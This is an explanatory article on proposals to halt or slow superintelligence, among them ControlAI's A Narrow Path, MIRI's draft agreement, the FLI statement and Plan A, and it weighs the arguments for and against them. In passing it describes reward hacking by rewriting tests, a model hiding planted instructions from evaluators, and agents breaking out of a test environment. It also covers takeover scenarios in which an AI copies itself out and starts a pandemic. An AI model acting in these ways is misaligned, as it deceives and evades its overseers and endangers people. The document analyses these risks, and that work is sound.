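# Narrow pathways to human survival under advanced AI: the proposed conditions and the case against them

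## What is meant by a narrow pathway to survival?

A narrow pathway to survival is a course of events in which humanity survives advanced artificial intelligence (AI) only because people meet several demanding conditions at once. The best-known condition is an enforced worldwide limit on building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies openly intend to build superintelligence. The people who speak of a narrow pathway are mostly researchers and campaigners at small nonprofits. They hold that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence and that competition pushes developers to build it anyway. They think human extinction or a permanent loss of human control is likely without unusual restraint. The phrase echoes the title of *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the nonprofit ControlAI published in October 2024.

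### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but it is not AGI because it does nothing else. A single system that could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a laboratory experiment about as well as the people who do those jobs would come much closer. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) finds "human-level" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He looks instead for autonomy, generality and intelligence combined in one system. He argues that a system lacking one of these can remain a tool.

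Superintelligence, or ASI, lies beyond that. The best chess programs already play far better than any grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have a comparable lead in scientific research, military planning and persuasion. Definitions differ in how broad this lead must be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) requires superiority at all cognitive tasks, while *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires it in "most or all domains". A system that outdid every human scientist and strategist but wrote poor novels would therefore meet the second definition but not the first.

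Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Suppose programmers ask a coding system to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the system rewrites the tests instead. It has achieved the measured result without repairing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Scher and colleagues count it among the faults that developers have tried and failed to train out of current models.

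An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. If a model could do the work of the engineers who built it, copies of it could design a better model, copies of that one could design the next, and each round might take less time than the last. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2024 podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who directs ControlAI, gave the example of GPT-4 contributing considerably to the development of GPT-5. He added that this is a matter of degree, since engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their companies' models to speed up their work.

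Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand such machines would need just under twelve days. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies, so a prohibition above 10²⁴ would have covered that model. Miotti regards compute as the best available stand-in for capability, though an imperfect one, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

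### The main proposals, 2023 to 2026

- 2023: Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty under which states would ban AI systems above a global compute cap.
- October 2024: ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, with Miotti as lead author according to Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, and asked governments to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while they built stable international oversight and a science of controllable AI.
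- March 2025: Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, asked governments to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and to favour controllable AI tools.
- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long studied alignment, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and asked for a worldwide stop to the work.
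- October 2025: signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until stated conditions hold.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence.
- July 2026: Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors asked the American and Chinese governments, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A*, to slow development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 and not in 2030.

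Miotti led two of the seven efforts, MIRI staff wrote two more, and Aguirre's institute organised the Statement. Agreement among the seven is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven unconnected groups would be.

### Necessary, sufficient or the best available bet

The narrow-pathway claim is that humanity will survive only if every condition in a plan is met. A plan might require, for example, that no country trains a model above a certain size and that inspectors can check this. People who discuss the narrow pathway often conflate three different claims.

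The necessity claim is that if any condition fails, humanity does not survive. One plausible scenario in which a condition fails and humanity survives is enough to refute it.

The sufficiency claim is that humanity survives if all the conditions hold. To refute it, a critic needs a believable case in which everyone follows the plan and disaster still happens.

The best-bet claim is that aiming at C1 to Cn gives humanity a better chance of survival than any alternative proposed so far. This can be true even if the plan will probably fail, so a critic who wants to refute the claim has to offer a better plan.

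If the conditions are necessary, survival is at most as likely as all of them being met. If they are sufficient, survival is at least that likely, and if they are only the best bet, neither limit applies. Doubting that a global agreement will happen is therefore a reason to think survival unlikely only if the agreement is necessary, and that claim needs its own argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares state the claim most starkly in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central sentence, as quoted by Scher and colleagues, is more qualified. It says that extinction follows if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. On this view, humanity needs everyone to refrain from building superintelligence until methods and understanding have changed a great deal. Whether a treaty would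 achieve that is a separate question.

Scher and colleagues make both a weaker and a stronger claim about whether a halt is necessary. They call preventing ASI until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution", and their argument is meant to work even for a reader who puts the chance of extinction at 10%. That reader gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving without a halt, so for them a halt is necessary to keep the risk tolerable, not to survive. The stronger claim is that avoiding extinction would require global coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Their claim about sufficiency is limited to delay. They believe their agreement would be "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", but survival afterwards would still depend on what researchers did with the time.

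Miotti claims that the proposed measures are necessary and, in a limited sense, sufficient. In the Future of Life Institute interview he said that humanity will die, or quite likely die, if the world rushes ahead, and that he himself believes it will die. He called the rule that AIs should not improve AIs a "necessary condition" for a safety regime that works, arguing that AIs that did so could break through every other limit. The claim of sufficiency is that the measures together would stop superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti described that figure as a "forcing function" because it made the drafters check whether the measures would work for that long. He claimed less for his 2023 treaty, which he offered as a template for reducing risk without saying that it would be enough.

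Aguirre's concern is human control. A superintelligence might treat people well or might not, he writes, "but the future would belong to it, not us". In his view, closing the gates is therefore necessary to keep humans in charge, and showing that people could live comfortably under a benevolent superintelligence would not answer his argument. Solving alignment would not settle the matter either, because he thinks many of the dangers, including extreme concentration of power, would remain. He allows that humanity might later choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely.

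The AI Futures Project makes the best-bet claim explicitly. Its staff recommend Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of". They don't predict that it will happen, though they think it "plausible enough to aim for". The blogger Scott Alexander contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He reports that Kokotajlo means the plan as a minimum standard, so that anyone with a different policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that is at least as good. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quote him as expecting that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". This forecast is consistent with his recommendation, since he can recommend a plan that he expects governments not to follow.

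### A ban, a halt and a slowdown

The proposed measures also differ, and critics sometimes argue against one while quoting another. A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence. A halt is a long stop to advances in general AI capability, enforced across countries. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of AI progress without stopping it.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls only for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It sets no compute threshold, proposes no inspectorate, and does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists.

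The Statement's brevity made a very wide coalition possible. When the Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as supporters. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch. By late July 2026 it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

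The signatories agree on the demand, but not necessarily on the reasons for it. The preamble lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, threats to national security and extinction, and someone concerned only about the first could sign sincerely. A signature is therefore not evidence that the signatory thinks a ban is necessary or sufficient for survival. The signatories also describe the demand differently. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. One commentary, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, interprets it as ruling out actions with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. Under that interpretation, most AI development could continue.

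The institute released a poll alongside the Statement, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is close to what the signatories ask. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, made a stronger claim, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who support the current unregulated development, but people can oppose unregulated development without having a view about a race.

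A halt would cover less capable systems than a ban on superintelligence would. Scher and colleagues would stop capability advances before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, while leaving today's systems in use. Part of their reason is that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so a limit has to be set well below the point of danger. This uncertainty is also a problem for those who want only a ban, because a law against superintelligence is hard to apply if developers cannot tell in advance what a training run will produce. Miotti nonetheless maintains that preventing superintelligence "doesn't mean stopping other AI development", and he expects AI to transform work and education during his proposed 20 years without superintelligence.

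Plan A would slow the development of superintelligence, spreading it over "maybe a decade or so" when it might otherwise take a single year, as Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives the main reason for not simply stopping, which is that agreements between rivals tend to decay and hidden or ever cheaper hardware would gradually undermine this one, so the parties need to use the time while it holds. The plan still includes a long pause in the mid-2030s, and Rodriguez and Cox note that it may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. This pause differs from the MIRI halt mainly in the level of AI capability at which it begins. Larsen, Kokotajlo and their co-authors would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use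 it to work on alignment, whereas Scher and colleagues would stop before any AI could take over AI research.

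## Why would survival depend on restrictive conditions?

A halt and a slowdown would both forbid work that AI companies badly want to do. The argument for forbidding it has five premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, and they may do so soon.
2. Present methods do not let developers choose an AI's goals or check what those goals are.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill or permanently disempower humanity, and nobody could correct the first failure.
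4. Competition keeps any single company or state from stopping on its own.
5. A superintelligence built anywhere endangers people everywhere.

The conclusion is that only a limit binding everyone will suffice.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answer objections in a long online supplement. *The Problem* is MIRI's own statement of the case, and Scher and colleagues add the part about states and rivalry. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the legal site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He found it vivid but not conclusive, because it does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

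### Can developers build it, and how soon?

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the evolution of the human brain, but a company can multiply an AI's computing power by connecting more chips. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could outplay every human three days later.

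Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict when superintelligence will arrive. In Kraus's summary, they expect it because companies plan to build it and would profit from it, because AI may come to automate AI research, and because no law of physics prevents silicon minds from matching or surpassing biological ones. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median estimates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

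Go is a favourable example, though. Computers played full games of chess in the 1950s but did not win a match against a reigning world champion until 1997. If AI research is more like chess, systems about as good as human researchers could be at work for years before anything vastly better exists.

Many critics object to Plan A because they think superintelligence is a long way off. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi calls this the loudest objection to the plan and in some ways the best. He believes the critics are wrong, but he agrees that anyone who shares their forecast should oppose the plan and say so plainly.

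Published researchers now forecast earlier dates for advanced AI, but their answers don't settle when it will arrive. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round. In December 2024 the respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2059 in the 2022 one. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right, and the survey's authors say the size of the gap is unexplained.

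Someone who believes the later date has little reason to want a halt now. But the argument can still hold if the date is late, because it requires only that superintelligence arrive before anyone knows how to control it. A later arrival helps if alignment researchers use the extra time well.

### Can developers choose an AI's goals?

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. To make a large language model, engineers start with billions of numbers, called weights, and run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them using trillions of words of text. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as "grown, not crafted". They compare an engineer's understanding of the weights to a parent's understanding of a baby's DNA. Researchers can sometimes find features inside a model that correlate with particular inputs or outputs, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit the weights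 to give the model a chosen goal.

A system has a goal in this sense if it behaves as though it wants something, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves as though it wants to win, since it defends its pieces and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them. Companies are trying to build agents that complete long projects despite obstacles, and MIRI expects training for such projects to produce the same persistence. It is harder to control which goals the agents will pursue. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and it produced a taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. Similarly, training might produce an AI whose goals match its developers' wishes in every training situation but diverge from them elsewhere.

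Tests of behaviour may not reveal whether an AI has the right goals. An AI that had the wrong goals and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well while developers could still change it. MIRI cites an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions during training hid them from its evaluators. The experiment is good evidence that a model can conceal an aim. But because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, it provides no evidence about how often ordinary training produces aims that a model would have reason to conceal.

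The most encouraging evidence on the other side is the behaviour of the models people already use. Kraus observes that the precursors of any future superintelligence are, so far, mostly fairly harmless chat assistants. He also thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because AI developers routinely pause training, try out clever test cases and make changes, which no engineer could do with natural selection, and because they have to sell lawful, useful products. MIRI replies that this work shapes surface behaviour, much as a trainer can teach a tiger not to eat him without making it care whether he survives. Even that behaviour isn't always reassuring. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts that in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company.

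Neither side's evidence settles the question. Whether a model breaks rules to complete a task or behaves politely, its behavior is not enough to establish whether its goals are compatible with human life. The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, that developers cannot currently verify an AI's goals. It does not support the stronger claim, which MIRI also makes, that a superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals.

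The premise covers only present methods, but the conclusion also requires that methods still fail when somebody builds a superintelligence. MIRI expects that they will, and thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few people can tell a sound solution from a fatal one. Kraus is more hopeful, mainly because AI systems might speed up the research.

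If hardly anyone can recognise a correct solution, as MIRI argues, it is unclear who could say when the halt it proposes should end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus about its methods. This assumes that a longer halt would produce people who can recognise correct solutions, as well as more research.

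### Would a misaligned superintelligence win?

MIRI argues that an AI might remove humanity even if it were merely indifferent to people, much as builders clear the weeds from a construction site. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, and people use resources, can switch machines off and could build a rival AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that advanced AI could defeat humanity, comparing the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, completing about two hundred years of thought every week. It concedes that experiments would not speed up in proportion, but expects such minds to find ways of needing fewer of them.

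Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, rejects this way of thinking. In his reaction to Plan A, which thezvi quotes, he describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not. He says each side holds its view so intuitively that discussion hardly gets started, and thezvi admits he has not found an argument that persuades people on Lee's side.

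Near-omnipotence is more than the premise requires, however. A chess program doesn't have to play perfectly to beat every grandmaster, only better than they do. Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over a similar point in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, where the proposed limit was chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to make some systems unpredictable. One replied that a good pinball player doesn't predict the ball's whole path but keeps it where the flippers can still reach it. That answers the claim that a superintelligence would have to foresee everything, but Lee can still doubt that extra intelligence is as useful against armies and power stations as it is in chess.

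Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers gave a physical reason for that doubt in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. The researchers argued that a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and would have as much reason to preserve humanity as people have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. MIRI replies that people stopped keeping horses in large numbers once they had cars. The researchers had accepted that an AI might find people superfluous in a fully automated economy, but they thought such an economy was far off and expected chances to intervene at every stage on the way. AI's dependence on human labour therefore protects people while it lasts, but companies are working to end it.

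Kraus points to more immediate obstacles. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that copies itself out of its company's computers, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. He points out that better security at the company and the laboratories would make the copying and the pandemic harder to carry out, and that cheap AI monitors could read everything such a system writes. MIRI replies that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. But each failed attempt would warn people, so the reply holds only for an AI that can hide its preparations or be nearly sure of success. The premise is much weaker for a system only moderately cleverer than people, which is the case Kraus emphasizes.

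### Would there be warnings and a second chance?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail. MIRI thinks this method won't work for superintelligence, because its makers would have to solve many problems on the "first critical try", the first time a system has a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, whose defects may appear only when it is too far away to repair.

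A common objection is that AI will improve gradually, so each generation helps developers make the next one safe. Kraus doesn't see why the book expects a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to be a point of no return. He suspects it assumes a sudden jump in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The book's online supplement replies that an AI developers can test without risking their lives operates under different conditions from one that could kill them. However slowly capability grows, some system will be the first that could take over, and no earlier test will have covered that situation.

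They are right about that, but it does not follow that the safety methods would fail. The first passenger flight of a new airliner differs from all its test flights, yet the test flights are still good evidence. AI is a harder case because the system might respond to the difference, behaving well because it cannot yet win. Gradual progress would be a real safeguard if researchers could reliably detect such concealment in weaker models. Otherwise, even a decade of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

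Warnings would also have to change what people do. Kraus complains that in the Sable story no government has meaningful AI rules and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. In reality, the United States government has already intervened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity is not good at responding to shocks, a generalisation that Kraus thinks would need a book of its own. MIRI gives a more specific reason for pessimism, which is that the more an economy relies on AI, the more it costs to switch AI off.

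Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait for a warning, besides the difficulty of predicting when a model will become dangerous. Once developers have trained a dangerous model, a government has to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires far more intrusive inspection. By the time a government that waits has better evidence of danger, less intrusive controls may no longer be enough. This argument holds even if AI progress is gradual, and it is a stronger reason for acting early than the space-probe comparison.

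### Why can't the cautious stop on their own?

If one developer stops, others continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. They note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that people at the company understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first".

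Companies do sometimes hold back. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from general release, and some of the forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought such restraint could replace government action. But a company that withholds a finished model loses some sales without falling behind its competitors. It would fall behind if it stopped developing better models, and the premise is that no company will do that alone.

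The premise about competition is also in tension with the premise about lethality. Suppose a company believes that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction whoever builds it, and that its rivals will build it anyway. Dropping out would leave the risk unchanged and give the benefits to someone else. Now suppose every developer is nearly certain that whoever builds it will die with everyone else. Then there are no benefits to compete for, and no developer has a reason to build it, whatever the others do. Competition is therefore most dangerous when developers think the risk is moderate or underestimate it. This fits the expectation of Scher and colleagues that world leaders would act if they understood the danger. It also explains why they still want enforcement, since one optimist with enough chips could build superintelligence even if everyone else refrained.

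That last step depends on the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. MIRI says it makes no difference whether a private company or an army builds it, or whether the country is a democracy. It argues that the builder would not possess it the way a state possesses a bomb, so having the "right" people build it first would not help.

Critics who think AI systems would check one another deny that survival depends on restrictive conditions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reasoning premise by premise. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AIs the way spam filters block unwanted mail. Kraus adds that billions of capable agents might exist before the first full superintelligence.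 Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

Scher and colleagues add that in some fields, possibly including biological weapons, attack may take fewer resources than defence. In others, defenders may win eventually but lose at first, because attackers can use a new AI before anyone has hardened the power grid against it. A balance between AIs is thus an alternative to the premise only if most of them are reasonably well aligned. A reader who rejects the claims about developers' control over AI goals therefore has less reason to accept that one rogue system endangers the whole world.

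### Which premises can the argument not do without?

The argument does not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. An early arrival makes a limit more urgent, but a late one is still dangerous if alignment remains unsolved. The argument also depends less on competition than it seems to. If every developer were willing to stop voluntarily, survival would still require all of them to refrain, but it would not require inspectors to enforce this.

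The argument depends on every one of its claims about why superintelligence is dangerous. The case for a ban on grounds of misalignment fails if developers learn in time to give an AI the goals they intend, or if people can contain or correct a misaligned system. If the danger stayed local, a country could protect itself by banning superintelligence at home.

The argument depends on three claims: that someone will build superintelligence before alignment is solved, that such a system will have the wrong goals, and that a system with the wrong goals will take over. A person who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 12.5% for all three together. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not intervene soon. To reach 90% by multiplying these three probabilities, they would have to average almost 97% for each claim.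 The objections above make that much confidence hard to justify, though they do not refute any of the claims.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The speakers rarely disagreed about present facts, and their differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about what causes what. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, but the result gives some hope that evidence could narrow the dispute.

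### What risk do experts estimate?

The most quoted figures come from the AI Impacts surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 question about the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts about a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose results NDTV reported in September 2026, asked more than 270 experts about smaller disasters.

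| Survey and date | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, 19 May to 10 June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
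| The same panel, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | Median 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, reported September 2026 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years, without more safeguards | 10% | NDTV |

In the table, 10% appears three times, for three different outcomes. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. The AI Impacts question comes closest to the narrow-pathway claim, but its 10% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

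The survey's sample and age are also reasons for caution. In December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The organisers believe the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. The results appeared in September 2026, when the answers were more than eighteen months old.

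Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of the questions assume an existential-risk perspective, he said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that four versions of the extinction question drew similar answers, and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page. The completion rate shows that few people gave up partway, but not how people who refused to begin, as Dietterich did, would have answered.

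A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that in December 2024 a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, so a layperson has no consensus to defer to. One of his readers points out that some of the low estimates probably assume that governments will restrict AI in time. Estimates that are low for that reason support restricting AI, so it is a mistake to cite them against it.

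Prominent individuals have been speaking more bluntly. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though International Business Times also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it. MIRI quotes an April 2024 remark in which he put the existential threat above 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance above 10% within ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These people know the technology well, but reporters sought them out because they were alarmed, so their statements are little evidence of how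 common the alarm is.

### What follows if the risk is only 10%?

With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 830 million expected deaths. Scher and colleagues intend their case for a halt to hold even at 10%. They observe that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident but agrees that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Another of Hanania's readers says that estimates of 2% and 17% should lead to much the same policy.

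Richards and his co-authors liken this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to outweigh any doubt that God exists. They argue that if a loss is treated as infinite, even the most improbable version of it outweighs every other problem. But the argument from 10% uses a finite loss and a probability that nobody would ignore when boarding an aircraft. Their better objection is that the true probability is far lower. The comparison with nuclear power is weak on this point, because engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from decades of operating records, while the 10% for AI is a summary of guesses about something that has never happened.

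Even if the figure is right, it supports a less sweeping conclusion. A halt postpones superintelligence, so its benefit is the risk of building now minus the risk that remains, which includes the risk of building later and any dangers the halt creates. Suppose the remaining risk is 6%. For someone who puts the risk of building now at 95%, a halt removes 89 percentage points, enough to justify almost any sacrifice. It removes only four points for someone who puts that risk at 10%. Four points still amount to 332 million expected lives, but if the remaining risk were 12%, the second person should oppose the halt, while the first person's case for it would barely change.

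If the risk is 10%, the word "only" in the conclusion needs a separate defence. A slowdown or a shorter pause might remove most of the same risk while doing less harm, and Scher and colleagues say that a delay of five years could reduce it substantially. They prefer a long halt because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and they reject licensing AI developers because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may find these reasons persuasive but, unlike someone who puts it at 95%, has to weigh them against the harm a long halt would do.

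Many AI researchers now accept some version of the weaker conclusion. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority includes supporters of each policy, and a 10% risk alone is not enough to show which is better.

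## What conditions does A Narrow Path set, and do today's systems meet them?

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, is unusually specific about what governments should forbid. It sets four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs (systems whose abilities nobody can state in advance), and a limit that keeps general intelligence below the superhuman level. Only the limit on general intelligence still holds. AI companies already use AI to build better AI, they sell general systems whose abilities they discover after training, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment.

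### The three phases

In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately adopt laws to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Those laws would not last long if countries kept competing, so in Phase 1, Stability, governments would set up international institutions to hold rivals to the same limits and stop rogue groups. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would develop a science of intelligence and use it to build "transformative" AI, which could automate a good deal of work and speed up research but would remain a tool under human control. The phases overlap because ControlAI wants governments to create the institutions and lay the scientific foundations during the 20 years.

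Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute interview that superintelligence might be three to fifteen years away. He did not think the plan depended much on the exact figure, because even fifteen years is a short deadline for governments. He added that people who know how long it takes to build institutions tend to find twenty years too short.

The limit on general intelligence addresses the danger directly, and the other conditions protect that limit. An AI that could improve itself, or leave the computers its developers confined it to, could exceed any limit. Developers also need to know what a system can do to tell whether it is within the limit.

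### Who would enforce the conditions?

ControlAI wants each country to have an AI regulator with some independence from politicians. Under *A Narrow Path*, this regulator could stop a training run, close a project, permanently revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud providers would have to know who their customers are and be ready to shut a model down in an emergency. One early reader objected that a provider might hesitate because a shutdown would lose it money. The reader suggested giving the regulator a shutdown switch and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly.

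ControlAI has since turned the plan into a campaign. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, it invites the public to press for these measures through ordinary politics and reports that it has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. It has also written briefs for particular countries, and the American one suggests that its proposed regulator could be funded by fees from the companies it oversees, much as the Food and Drug Administration is.

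ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for use in any country, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators and creating three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Present plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Track hardware and identify customers |
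| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Show that changes to the model stay within the rules; approval is automatic if capability does not rise significantly |

Together, the first two thresholds prevent a single unlicensed data centre from quickly training a model that needs a licence. A centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten such centres could do it in under four months if they lost no speed by working together, though Miotti points out that distant chips exchange data slowly.

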